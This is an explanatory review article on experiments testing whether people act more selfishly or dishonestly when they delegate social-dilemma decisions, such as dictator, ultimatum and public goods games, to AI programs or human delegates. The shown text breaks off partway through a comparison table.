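# Does delegating social dilemma decisions to AI agents make people more selfish?

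## What does the question mean, and how do experiments test it?

People increasingly let software make decisions for them when their own interests conflict with those of others. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an apartment building whose tenants share solar panels and a battery. Each tenant has an AI program that has to cover her household's needs without draining the battery for everyone else. The tenant is the *principal*, the person who benefits from the decision. The program is her *delegate* because it makes the decision for her, and a human building manager could also be a delegate. The tenants face a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Each tenant does better if her program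 fully charges her car tonight, but if every program does this, the battery will be empty by midnight.

Economists have long studied people who act on behalf of others, mostly asking how to keep the two sides aligned when their goals differ and one knows more than the other. Whether AI delegates make people more or less cooperative and honest is a newer question. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists it as still open. Researchers mostly study it with small games played for real money, comparing participants who play for themselves with others who tell a machine how to play.

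### The games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a second player who has no say. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, used a $10 version to test whether people offload responsibility for the split onto an AI. The selfish choice is to keep all $10. The game is not strictly a social dilemma, because the two payoffs always total $10, but it measures very little besides generosity.

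In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of the $10, and if the other player, the responder, rejects it, both get nothing. A purely selfish proposer would offer the smallest amount the responder will accept. Responders usually reject offers below about 30% of the total, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so a proposer who offers $4 may be trying to be fair or only trying to avoid rejection.

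In the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoff in each case. The prisoner's dilemma numbers come from Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues' *Economic Games* (2021), and the stag hunt numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The snowdrift numbers are calculated with the formula in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, using a benefit of 6 and a cost of 4.

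| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Both defect | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (7 instead of 5) or defects (3 instead of 1), so defecting is the selfish choice. If both defect, each gets 3 instead of the 5 they would get if both cooperated.

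In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Defecting means hunting the hare. A player gets 4 if both hunt the stag, 0 if she hunts it alone, and 3 if she hunts the hare. If her partner hunts the stag with probability *p*, hunting it is worth 4*p* to her on average, so even a purely self-interested player will cooperate if she trusts her partner enough to put *p* above three quarters.

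In the snowdrift game, two people are in a car blocked by snow. Getting home is worth 6 to each, and digging costs 4, which they split if both dig. The selfish choice is to stay in the car while the other digs. But self-interest favours digging when the other person probably won't, since digging alone earns 2 and a player earns 0 if neither digs. If the other person digs with probability *p*, digging earns 2 + 2*p* on average and staying put earns 6*p*, so a self-interested player digs when *p* is below one half.

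This makes a fall in cooperation hard to interpret in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. In the stag hunt, a principal who tells her program to hunt hare may have become greedier, or she may expect the other side's program to hunt hare. Greed is the weaker explanation, because mutual cooperation is the best outcome for her too. Beliefs can also matter in the prisoner's dilemma, even though a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does. Thielmann and colleagues point out that any game with simultaneous moves involves players' beliefs about each other, and someone who would gladly return cooperation may defect because she does not expect any. The dictator game avoids this problem because the dictator has nobody's behaviour to guess. For the other games, researchers need to ask participants what they expect as well as record what they choose.

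Larger groups play the linear public goods game. Say four players have $10 each and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally. Each dollar in the pot returns 50 cents to every player, including the one who gave it. Giving a dollar therefore costs the giver 50 cents but leaves the group as a whole a dollar richer, so the selfish choice is to give nothing. Each player ends with $20 if everyone gives everything and $10 if nobody gives. A player who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with $25.

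Two other group games are also relevant. In the collective-risk dilemma, members contribute money over several rounds towards a target and risk losing whatever they kept if the group misses it. In the common-pool resource game, players harvest from a shared stock that regrows, and heavy harvesting now leaves less for everyone later.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from a cheating task. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported them, earning one cent per point reported, so the selfish choice was to report ten sixes. No other player loses money when a participant lies, so the task measures honesty. It is relevant to social dilemmas only to the extent that whatever stops people from lying also stops them from taking more than their share.

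### Three meanings of "more selfish"

If each of the four players from the earlier example starts with $10, plays for herself and gives $5, everyone ends with $15. When the players delegate, each sends a program to play in her place.

The players might give more selfish instructions. If they tell their programs to give $2 and the programs do so, everyone ends with $12. The programs might also act more selfishly than instructed. If the players tell them to give $5 but they give $2, everyone also ends with $12, so a researcher cannot tell from the payoffs alone whether the people or the programs are responsible. A selfish instruction can also have no effect on the payoffs. If the players tell the programs to give $0 but the programs refuse and give $5, everyone still gets $15.

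The remaining meaning is that the group ends up worse off, which researchers usually measure by adding up all the payoffs. This can happen even when people's requests don't change. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, describe many AI assistants that share one online service, which slows down for everybody when too many of them use it heavily. As a hypothetical example, a user who used to check prices there twice a day might ask an assistant to find a good deal, and the assistant might check every minute. With a few hundred such users, the service would become very slow, even though nobody had become greedier and the assistants had followed their instructions. Köbis and colleagues similarly point out that even if the share of dishonest requests stays the same, total dishonesty rises when people delegate more often.

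Total payoffs are also an incomplete measure, because they don't show how the payoffs are divided between the players. In the prisoner's dilemma above, one-sided defection gives a total of 8, higher than the 6 from mutual defection, although one player is left with 1.

### How a principal tells a machine what to do

The *delegation interface* is how a principal instructs a machine. Experiments use four main kinds, and Köbis and colleagues tested all four with the die-roll task, which makes them easy to compare.

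With explicit rules, the principal specifies what the machine should report for each of the six die rolls. To cheat, she has to enter something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a rule interface for a group game in which each participant set five values: an opening contribution, a threshold for what the others had given in the previous round, and the amounts to give when the others were above, at or below that threshold.

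With example data, the principal picks the records the machine learns from. Participants in the die-roll task chose among three datasets. One had honest reports, one had reports that sometimes exceeded the roll, and one had only sixes as reports. Each dataset listed ten rolls but only five reports, to give participants some of the uncertainty of a programmer who skims the data. The machine then randomly adjusted its own reports by amounts that depended on the chosen dataset.

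Setting a goal requires even less detail from the principal. The principal turned a dial with seven notches, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The dial set a target between 35, the sum of the true rolls, and 60, the highest possible total. The program then changed randomly chosen rolls until they added up to the target, so the principal never had to specify which ones to falsify.

With written instructions, the principal writes to a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) in ordinary sentences. The instructions can range from exact rules to vague hints. This is the only one of these interfaces that works unchanged for a human delegate.

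In some studies, principals choose a ready-made delegate instead of giving instructions. In another version of their group game, Fernández Domingos and colleagues offered five programs labelled only with letters, so that the names would not suggest which one was fair.

### What each comparison can show

The most direct test compares people who decide for themselves with people who delegate. If people are assigned to the groups at random, a difference between the groups comes from delegation, but not necessarily from the machine. Someone who plays ten rounds herself can react to the others as she goes, whereas someone who sets up a program decides once, before the start, and planning ahead might change her choice even without software. The results also depend on how honest people are when they don't delegate. People tend to report die rolls more honestly when the die appears on a screen than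 when they roll it in private, so participants who report for themselves in the on-screen version have much more room to become less honest through a machine than to become more honest.

Comparing a machine delegate with a human one deals with the first of these problems, because the principal hands over the decision in both cases. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people do three tasks in random order: write an instruction for a person, write one for a chatbot, and report the rolls themselves. A further 975 people acted as the human delegates. The researchers also gave human delegates some instructions written for a machine, and machine delegates some written for a person, without telling either. This let them separate what principals asked for from how readily each kind of delegate complied. However, the comparison needs an interface that suits both kinds of delegate. People don't instruct a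 colleague by setting a dial marked "maximize profit", so a study that finds no difference between humans and machines with written instructions doesn't show what people do with a dial.

Experiments can make delegation compulsory or voluntary. Compulsory delegation keeps the groups comparable, but it includes many people who would never choose to delegate. Voluntary delegation is more realistic, but it introduces selection, because people who choose to delegate may already differ from those who don't. Suppose 20 of every 100 people would cheat with or without a machine. If all 100 are offered a machine, and the 20 cheats and 30 honest people accept, then 40% of those who delegate cheat, compared with 20% in a group that had no machine, even though the machine has not changed anyone's behaviour.

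Selection could have skewed the results of the voluntary die-roll study. Köbis and colleagues offered delegation to 596 of its 801 participants, 306 accepted, and the main analysis compared those 306 with a control group that had no such choice. It would be safer to compare everyone who had the option, including those who declined it, with everyone who didn't have it. However, the researchers had already run a compulsory version and found almost the same pattern, which would be unlikely if selection explained most of the effect.

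Comparing one interface with another keeps the machine and the act of delegating constant and varies only how the principal gives the order. This comparison is the most useful one for a designer, but it cannot show whether people delegate more selfishly than they act unless the study also has a group that decides for itself. The interfaces also differ in how likely a random choice is to look honest, which makes their honesty rates harder to compare. Only one of the dial's seven notches counts as fully honest, so a participant who clicked at random would look honest one time in seven, compared with one time in three with the datasets. On the rule form, the participant would have to match all six numbers. Köbis and colleagues repeated their analysis using the reported rolls instead of the honest-or-not categories, and the main findings held. That answers part of the objection, but careless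 clicking on the dial would also raise the reported rolls.

Few studies make more than two of these comparisons. The widest design so far is a programme by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, described by their research centre, RC Trust (2026). They planned for 3,200 participants across the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. Participants decide for themselves, have to delegate, or choose whether to delegate, and the delegates are instructed through rules, goals, training data or written prompts. The description mentions no human delegates, so the programme can test whether delegating to a machine changes people's choices, but not whether delegating to a person would have the same effect.

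## Why might handing over a decision change it?

Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe two competing hypotheses. Acting through machines may make people care less about others, or it may reduce the effects of revenge and fear of betrayal, which can destroy cooperation. In the first case, a tenant who would never unplug a neighbour's heater to charge her own car might tell her program to "keep my car charged", even if that also leaves the neighbour's flat cold. In the second, a tenant who would drain a shared battery out of spite whenever a neighbour used too much might set up a fair program on Sunday and leave it alone all week.

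### The cost of breaking a norm

People often give money away even when nobody could punish them for keeping it. Economists explain this by assuming that falling short of a social norm has a psychological cost. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, use a simple formula for this, which they credit to Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018):

u = x − γ(c − c∗)² if c is below c∗, and u = x otherwise

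Here u is how well off a person feels, x is the money she ends up with, c is how much she contributes, c∗ is how much the norm requires, and γ (gamma) is how strongly she wants to follow the norm. Because the formula squares the shortfall, missing the norm by 4 tokens feels four times as bad as missing it by 2.

Suppose that each token she contributes has a net cost to her of 0.5, as in the public goods game above, and that the norm, c∗, is 10 tokens. If she is d tokens short of the norm, giving slightly more costs her 0.5 per token and reduces her discomfort by about 2γd per token. She does best when these are equal, at d = 0.25/γ, so she contributes c∗ − 0.25/γ, or zero if that is negative.

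If her γ is 0.05, she gives 5 tokens. She gives nothing if delegation halves γ to 0.025, and 7.5 tokens if it doubles γ to 0.1.

The same change in γ affects some people's contributions much more than others'. Someone with a γ of 0.5 gives 9.5 tokens, and still gives 9 if delegation halves her γ. Someone with a γ of 0.02 gives nothing with or without delegation. A large average drop would therefore come mostly from people with intermediate values of γ, who contribute but would welcome a reason not to.

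Delegation could also change the norm, if people thought a program was allowed to be greedier than its owner. Niszczota and Antoniou tested something close to this with 1,153 people in the UK, who earned a bonus for guessing how appropriate most others would rate each way of splitting £10 in the dictator game. The most common response was the same whether a person made the split or a language model made it for her. Participants rated the language model's offers as less appropriate overall, so the study gives little sign that people hold machines to a lower standard.

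A third possibility is that the principal thinks less about the money. If she gives the cost of 0.5 per token only half as much weight, she contributes 7.5 tokens, as she would if γ had doubled. Researchers therefore cannot tell from contributions alone which part of the formula delegation has changed, and have to vary the situation to find out.

### Reasons to expect more selfishness

Köbis and colleagues argue that people pass up profitable lies partly to avoid a *moral cost*, the discomfort of seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest. Delegating to a machine reduces this discomfort if the principal can get the dishonest result without describing it. She then has *plausible deniability*, because she can say she never asked for the selfish act she profited from. She has this excuse if she turned a dial towards profit, but not if she wrote explicit rules.

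The best-known evidence that excuses matter comes from an experiment without delegation. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators either take $6 and leave the other player $1, or take $5 and leave $5. When dictators could see both players' payoffs, 74% chose the fair split. In another version, a coin flip decided whether the other player's payoffs were swapped, which would make taking $6 better for both players. Dictators weren't told the result but could find out for free by clicking a button. About half didn't click. When the payoffs had not been swapped, every dictator who hadn't clicked took the $6, and only 37% of all dictators chose the fair split.

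*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment that shares the original's main title, tested whether people were only avoiding an extra click. Dictators opened one of two folders, so looking took no more effort than not looking. The share of fair choices still fell from 78% to 22%. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were only 27 dictators, but the direction matches the original. Even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what, which suggests that people want an excuse for themselves as well as for an audience.

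In another version, even closer to delegation, Dana and colleagues gave dictators a time limit, after which a computer picked one of the two splits at random. Several dictators let the time run out, although they seemed to have had long enough to decide, and more of those who did choose took the selfish option.

Delegating can also move blame onto someone else. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students into groups of four, with a dictator, a possible delegate and two receivers. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair one gave the dictator and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The dictator could choose a split or leave the choice to the delegate. Afterwards, one of the receivers could pay 1 point to take away up to 7 from the others.

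Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When a delegate chose it for them, the dictators lost only 1.31 points, while the delegates lost 3.96. This made delegation the most profitable option for dictators. 56% of them delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when receivers could not. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers never started to punish dictators more for delegating.

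Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign blame according to how much each player raised the chance of the bad outcome. In their main experiment, 17% of dictators chose the unfair split themselves and another 22% delegated to someone who chose it, so the chance of an unfair split was 39% before anyone moved. Delegating hardly changed this chance, since about 40% of delegates chose the unfair split. A delegate who did so raised the chance to 100%, so she should get nearly all the blame. Receivers punished dictators a little more than this predicts, giving them about a quarter of the punishment.

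But by the same reasoning, if the principal types a selfish rule into a program that does exactly as it is told, the blame should stay with her, because a selfish outcome is almost certain. A vague goal leaves more for the machine to decide, so it could shift more of the blame, if people are willing to blame a machine at all. Bartling and Fischbacher provide some evidence that they are. In one version of their experiment, dictators could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. Dictators lost 2.98 points after an unfair roll, compared with 4.64 if they chose the unfair split themselves. Delegating to the die therefore shifted some of the blame, though less than delegating to a person did.

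Shifting blame does not always make the outcome more selfish. When receivers could punish, groups ended up with the fair split 63% of the time without delegation and 61% with it, because most delegates chose fairly. When receivers could not punish, the figures were 35% without delegation and 20% with it, but each version had only about 35 groups, so that gap could easily be due to chance.

Principals who can choose among delegates can more easily get a selfish result. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less through agents, and in many cases close to nothing. Fernández Domingos and colleagues summarise the result by saying that principals tended to choose the agents who gave away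 the least. Bartling and Fischbacher describe how this leaves nobody feeling very responsible, because the principal did not make the decision and the agent was only carrying out orders. People who pick a ready-made program could also get a selfish result this way, without writing a selfish instruction.

The people who use a delegate as cover are often those who would otherwise be generous. Gawn and Innes (2019), in *Who delegates?*, compared two dictator games with identical payoffs, only one of which let dictators reach the selfish payoffs through a delegate. Almost everyone who delegated would otherwise have been generous, so selfish payoffs became more common overall. Selfish dictators tended to prefer choosing for themselves. This fits the formula, in which someone with a very low γ has hardly any discomfort to avoid, while someone with a moderate γ may need only a small excuse to act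 selfishly.

Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, likewise found that recipients got less from principals who kept the decision than they did when an agent decided. In these two studies the selfish people were the least keen to delegate, whereas the cheats in the hypothetical example of 100 people above were the keenest. A researcher who compared delegators only with people who chose not to delegate might therefore conclude that delegation makes people kinder, even if it had made the delegators less generous.

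Almost all of this evidence is about human delegates, who differ from programs. Bartling and Fischbacher's delegates earned more from the unfair split, so they had their own reason to choose it, and receivers had a reason to resent them. However, Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found that people also shift responsibility onto AI. In two experiments with 5,639 participants in total, people chose between a donation for one child's mosquito net and a larger one for seven children's vitamin A supplements, or delegated the choice. They delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. They also rated AI as better at moral decisions when they could delegate to it, particularly if the donation was real, which suggests that they were justifying the delegation to themselves. Neither donation affected participants' own pay,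 though, so the study doesn't show that people use AI to take more for themselves.

### Reasons to expect less selfishness

A *commitment device* fixes a choice in advance so that a person cannot change it later. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, explain why a program can work as one. The principal chooses the program before she has seen anyone else behave selfishly, when she has only the group's goal in mind. She cannot alter it during the game, even if she is tempted in round six to hold back and leave the others to contribute.

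The program also keeps a player from reacting to what looks like betrayal. Suppose two players each give 10 tokens per round and always copy what the other gave in the previous round. If one gives 4 by mistake, the other copies it in the next round, and they take turns giving 4 for the rest of the game. If both had told a program to give 10 every time, this pattern would never have started.

People who delegate can still have their programs retaliate. In Terrucha and colleagues' experiment, the programs set their contributions according to what the other members gave on average, so an owner could tell hers to give less when the others gave little. Delegation can also commit people to selfish choices as well as generous ones. A program instructed to give nothing will give nothing even when the group is two tokens short of its target, whereas its owner might have contributed.

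Planning ahead may also change what people want to do. Someone who has to write a rule for every case may think about how people in general ought to behave. According to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, de Melo and co-authors found in one experiment that participants were fairer when they programmed an agent than when they dealt with others directly, and suggested that people may fall back on social norms when they program. A related idea is that the immediate gain stands out less to someone setting up a program, and de Melo's group tested this with self-driving vehicles.

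Cool reflection can also make people more calculating. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several negotiation and trading studies in which participants designed agents that behaved more like the self-interested players of game theory than people do when they negotiate themselves. The effect of reflection may depend on what a careful person thinks the task is for. Fairness is easier to see as part of doing well in a game about a shared goal than in a negotiation, where the point is to get a good price.

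Delegation can also help people who want to cooperate but can't coordinate. In *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2019) gave each member of a four-person group 55 tokens in each of 12 rounds. Members could keep tokens, worth 2 points each, or put them into any of twelve shared projects. A project succeeded only if it received at least 132 tokens, so the group could fund only one, and members lost whatever they had put into a project that failed. If all four gave 33 tokens to the same high-return project, each earned 206 points, compared with 110 if everyone kept everything. If two gave their 33 tokens to one project and two gave theirs to another, each ended up with 44.

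In one study, members of some groups could give their tokens to an intermediary, a fellow member who decided where to put them. This raised the number of successful projects and people's earnings, but only when a rule forced the intermediary to spend all the tokens on the projects. Without the rule, members contributed even less than in groups with no intermediary. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite the study as evidence that delegation increases contributions, but this held only when the intermediary could not keep the tokens.

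Even if a program meets this condition by following instructions, in most experiments with machines each participant has her own program, and four separate programs can back four different projects just as easily as four people can. Corazzini and colleagues' intermediary instead pooled several people's tokens and made one decision for all of them. Their study is therefore better evidence for sharing one trustworthy delegate than for everyone having their own.

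### Choosing in advance and choosing in the moment

Economists already have a method for collecting decisions in advance, called the strategy method. A participant states what she would do in every situation that might arise, and the experimenter carries out the choice that applies. In the direct-response method, the experimenter asks her only once a situation has occurred.

Bartling and Fischbacher used both methods in the same experiment. Receivers stated how they would punish each possible combination of choices before they knew what the dictator or the delegate had done. Delegates chose only if the dictator had handed them the decision, so that they would be certain their choice counted. The punishment figures above therefore come from people imagining an unfair split rather than reacting to one.

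A consistent person would choose the same way under both methods. Suppose a situation has a one in four chance of arising, and her rule for it is to give away $4. The rule costs her only $1 on average, but the good it does is also only a quarter as likely, so the tradeoff is the same as when she decides after the situation arises. If people behave differently, the reason must be something this calculation leaves out, such as anger, temptation, or the effect of seeing all the cases side by side.

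Setting up a machine beforehand is a form of the strategy method, so comparing it with live play doesn't separate the effect of the machine from the effect of planning ahead. Adding a group that fills in the same choices on a form, with no machine involved, can separate them. Fernández Domingos and colleagues report that de Melo and colleagues did this in the experiment where programming an agent made people fairer. Participants who stated in advance what they would do in each scenario were as fair as those who programmed an agent. Planning ahead is therefore enough to explain the whole improvement in that experiment, and the machine may have had no effect.

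Planning ahead matters less in a one-round dictator game, where the dictator has the same information whether she splits the money herself or tells a program how to do it. It also matters less if an AI assistant checks with its owner at every step or lets her override it, since she is then deciding in the moment again.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in when they expect delegation to matter, which makes it possible to test them against each other.

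| Explanation | Expected effect of delegating | Stronger when | Weaker when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower moral cost through plausible deniability | More selfish instructions | The principal can stay vague, as with a profit dial | She has to spell out the selfish act |
| Shifted blame | More people delegate, and more of them get a selfish result | Others can see who decided and punish them | Nobody can hold the principal responsible |
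| Commitment | Contributions hold up over many rounds | Temptation grows as the game goes on | The game has one round, or she can revise the program midway |
| No reaction to betrayal | Contributions survive another player's selfish move | Others sometimes give too little | Her program copies what others do |
| Cooler deliberation | Choices move closer to what she thinks the task calls for | She has to set a rule for every case | The people she is compared with also choose in advance |
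| Less salient gain | Less selfish choices, even in a single round | The set-up screen draws attention away from her own payoff | The screen displays her own payoff prominently |

Several of these effects can occur at once. In a ten-round group game with a profit dial, for example, the dial would make it easier to ask for a selfish result, while fixing the setting in advance would stop people from retaliating. If the two effects were about equal, average contributions would not change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that delegation had no effect. Looking at each round separately would help, because the dial should lower contributions from the first round, while preventing retaliation can raise them only after someone has given too little.

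## Do people share money less fairly through a machine?

Experiments on dividing money have produced conflicting results. People who divided $10 through ChatGPT gave away less, while people who typed an offer into a simple computer program gave away slightly more. In both experiments the other player could at most refuse the money, so a low offer cannot have been a defence against a partner who might defect.

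### Paying someone through ChatGPT

Tontrup and Sprigman let the allocators in their $10 dictator game involve ChatGPT in the decision. If an allocator did so, ChatGPT delivered the payment code that the recipient needed. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% of allocators chose it anyway, and they transferred significantly less money.

People might give less through ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to responsibility. It puts distance between the two players, and it might persuade the allocator to choose a different amount. To rule out these explanations, Tontrup and Sprigman ran a control condition in which an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same steps. They conclude that people saw ChatGPT as able to take on some of the responsibility, which made keeping the money morally easier. Allocators who assigned more responsibility to the AI were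 also more likely to use it, but people who had used ChatGPT to keep more money also had a motive to call it responsible.

The allocators who chose ChatGPT were more often prosocial to begin with and would normally give more, which makes their lower giving more striking. Suppose prosocial allocators normally give $4 and selfish ones $1. A group that is 70% prosocial would then give $3.10 on average, and a group that is 50% prosocial would give $2.50. If the more prosocial group gives an average of $2 through ChatGPT, its members have cut their giving by $1.10 on average, even though they give only 50 cents less than the other group.

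Selection could still explain part of the gap, since a usually generous person may have picked ChatGPT when she wanted to keep more anyway. Comparing everyone offered ChatGPT with everyone offered the ordinary program would avoid this problem, but it would take a large sample to detect the smaller difference. If 35% of people use ChatGPT and each gives $1 less as a result, the average falls by only 35 cents.

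*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) compared pairs of humans who jointly played the dictator with pairs made up of a human and a machine. People felt as responsible and as guilty with a machine partner as with a human one, and their choices hardly differed. But a human partner already gives people a good excuse to be selfish, so people could still be more selfish with a machine than they are alone.

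### Handing over a donation

Hüholt and Szech provide better evidence that people prefer a machine when they want to avoid a decision. In their first experiment, 17% of participants delegated the choice between two donations when the delegate was an AI, compared with 7% when it was another participant. In the second, which used larger samples from Germany and the United States, the rates were 28% with an AI and 18% with another participant.

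If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do it more when the donation is real. This happened with an AI delegate, where 30% of people delegated a real donation and 26% a hypothetical one. With a human delegate, 16% delegated a real donation and 21% a hypothetical one, a reversal the researchers had not expected.

People also gave different reasons for delegating to an AI than to a human. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, although they knew nothing about how it worked. Only one of the 27 people who delegated to a human gave that reason, while 12 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its ability higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). Among those who could delegate only to a human, the rating was 2.47 either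 way. The small difference when AI was available suggests that people's trust in it may not be entirely honest, since an honest opinion of its ability should not depend on whether the donation is real.

Participants could not tell the AI what to do and never learned what it chose, so the study does not measure how selfish their instructions would have been.

### Fairer offers through a program

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) found the opposite in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*. They gave 197 American online workers 20 lottery tickets to divide in an ultimatum game and in an impunity game. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps her share even if the responder rejects the offer and gets nothing, so she has no reason to fear rejection. Some participants made their offer directly. Others programmed a "computer agent" to make it, which only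 meant entering the number of tickets to offer.

Participants offered an average of 7.22 tickets through the program and 6.39 directly, a small difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had already reported offers of 7.09 and 6.33 from 194 participants whose ages were nearly identical to those in the later paper. The two papers therefore almost certainly describe the same experiment and are not separate evidence. In the earlier paper, the increase did not differ significantly between the two games, which makes fear of rejection an unlikely explanation. It also did not differ significantly between people with cooperative and selfish dispositions.

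Participants also offered less when a program represented the other player (6.34 tickets) than when they faced a person (7.27). If the two effects simply add up, they nearly cancel out when both sides use programs, because the proposer's program raises offers by 0.83 tickets and the responder's lowers them by 0.93.

Delegation has larger effects on how people respond to unfair offers. In a second experiment, 198 responders faced offers of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. They accepted 62% of the time when deciding directly and 39% of the time when they had programmed an agent by marking "accept" or "reject" for each possible offer.

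De Melo and colleagues then repeated this with 300 people and added a strategy-method group, which filled in the same list in advance with no agent involved. This group accepted 46% of unfair offers, compared with 45% for those who programmed an agent and 60% for those who responded directly. In *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2017) replaced the strategy-method group with one that acted through a human representative. Participants accepted 37% of unfair offers through a program, 38% through a person and 53% directly.

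Planning ahead was therefore enough to make people share more fairly, whether a program, a person or nobody carried out the instructions. De Melo and colleagues think that people who compare many cases want to be consistent and use norms such as fairness to do so. If so, an assistant that has its owner fill in a list of cases should have the same effect, but one that takes a request like "get me a good deal" might not.

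This finding is weak evidence about selfishness, however, because in both games a responder who rejects an offer gives up her own tickets to protest unfair treatment of herself. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects 2 tickets loses those 2 and destroys the proposer's 18. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps 18 and the responder drops from 2 to 0, so the rejection makes the outcome even more unequal. De Melo and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they expected more concern for fairness through agents, but not more generosity.

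The advance-choice control also doesn't explain the higher offers, which are the evidence that concerns generosity. De Melo and colleagues ran it only with responders. A proposer enters a single number with or without a program, so she has no list of cases to compare. However, they cite a review by Oosterbeek and co-authors, who found that offers in ultimatum games are higher when experiments collect choices in advance. In 2016, De Melo and colleagues suggested that people worry about their reputation because a program represents them in many encounters. They set this idea aside in 2018 because participants were anonymous and met each partner only once. People may still carry habits from ordinary life into an anonymous experiment, but nobody has tested whether that happened here.

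### Tougher negotiators

In tasks that resemble bargaining, people's programs tend to negotiate harder than people do themselves. De Melo and colleagues report that Grosz and co-authors (2004) found this in a trading game in which players make each other offers. De Melo and colleagues saw something similar in their own last experiment, in which 96 participants sold a batch of phones to a buyer who made only tiny concessions. Participants who used an agent trained it with 21 example decisions, three for each stage of the negotiation.

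Participants reached a deal 23% of the time through an agent and 44% of the time directly. Through an agent, they lowered their demands by an average of 80 points over the negotiation and ended up demanding 484 of a possible 760 points. When negotiating directly, they lowered their demands by 266 points and ended up demanding 307. De Melo and colleagues interpret this as standing up to an unfair buyer, but it could equally be ordinary hard bargaining. Participants did not know what each term was worth to the buyer, so they could not work out a fair split, and a seller who cared only about her own points might also have conceded little.

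Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite two more studies that point the same way, Manistersky's work in *The development of the strategic behavior of peer designed agents* (2014) and a study by Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon (2014). The latter, *Can Agent Development Affect Developer's Strategy?*, found that building an agent changed the builder's own strategy and improved it on every measure of performance. This need not mean that the builders cared less about others. A companion paper, *Peer designed agents* (2014), demonstrates the effect in a penetration detection game, where the aim is to perform well and there is no money to share. People who think harder about such a task will probably get better at it, which brings them closer to the game-theoretic solution.

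Agents that people design themselves do not always behave differently from their designers. Mash, Lin and Sarne (2014), in *Peer-Design Agents for Reliably Evaluating Distribution of Outcomes in Environments Involving People*, found that a population of such agents closely reproduced the spread of behaviour among people. According to de Melo and colleagues, Azaria and co-authors found that people who programmed agents for a game about trust and revenge trusted others as much as people who played directly, but took slightly more revenge.

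### Choices that train an algorithm

People can also instruct a machine through their ordinary choices, if it learns from them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021), 161 dictators each chose 30 times between two ways of splitting money with a partner. An algorithm used these choices to predict what the dictator would choose in a 31st case, and both players received the predicted split plus the money from one of the earlier choices. The dictators knew about this from the start.

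When the players' interests conflicted, dictators chose the selfish option 66% of the time. This rate did not change significantly when they were told that the algorithm would also use their choices to decide for a future pair of strangers (68%), or when they also earned half of what the algorithm gave the future dictator (73%). It fell substantially, to 48%, only when they had a 50% chance of getting half of the future *receiver's* money instead.

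Self-interest can't be the whole reason. Even with that risk, about 90% of a dictator's expected earnings came from their own side of the split, so the selfish option still paid best on average. Klockmann and colleagues also ran a version with no future pair, in which the algorithm's decision for the current pair might be swapped. Dictators were more selfish there, at 58%, even though only 75% of their expected earnings came from their own side. Imagining oneself on the receiving end may matter more than the amount of money at risk, particularly when strangers are also affected.

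All the dictators in this experiment trained an algorithm, so there was no comparison group of people who decided only for themselves. But the results suggest that a notice such as "your choices will train an AI that affects others" won't do much to make people fairer.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Study | What the machine receives | Stakes | Who decides whether to use it | What the recipient knows |
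|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tontrup and Sprigman | A transfer to carry out | $10 | The allocator | Gets a payment code from ChatGPT |
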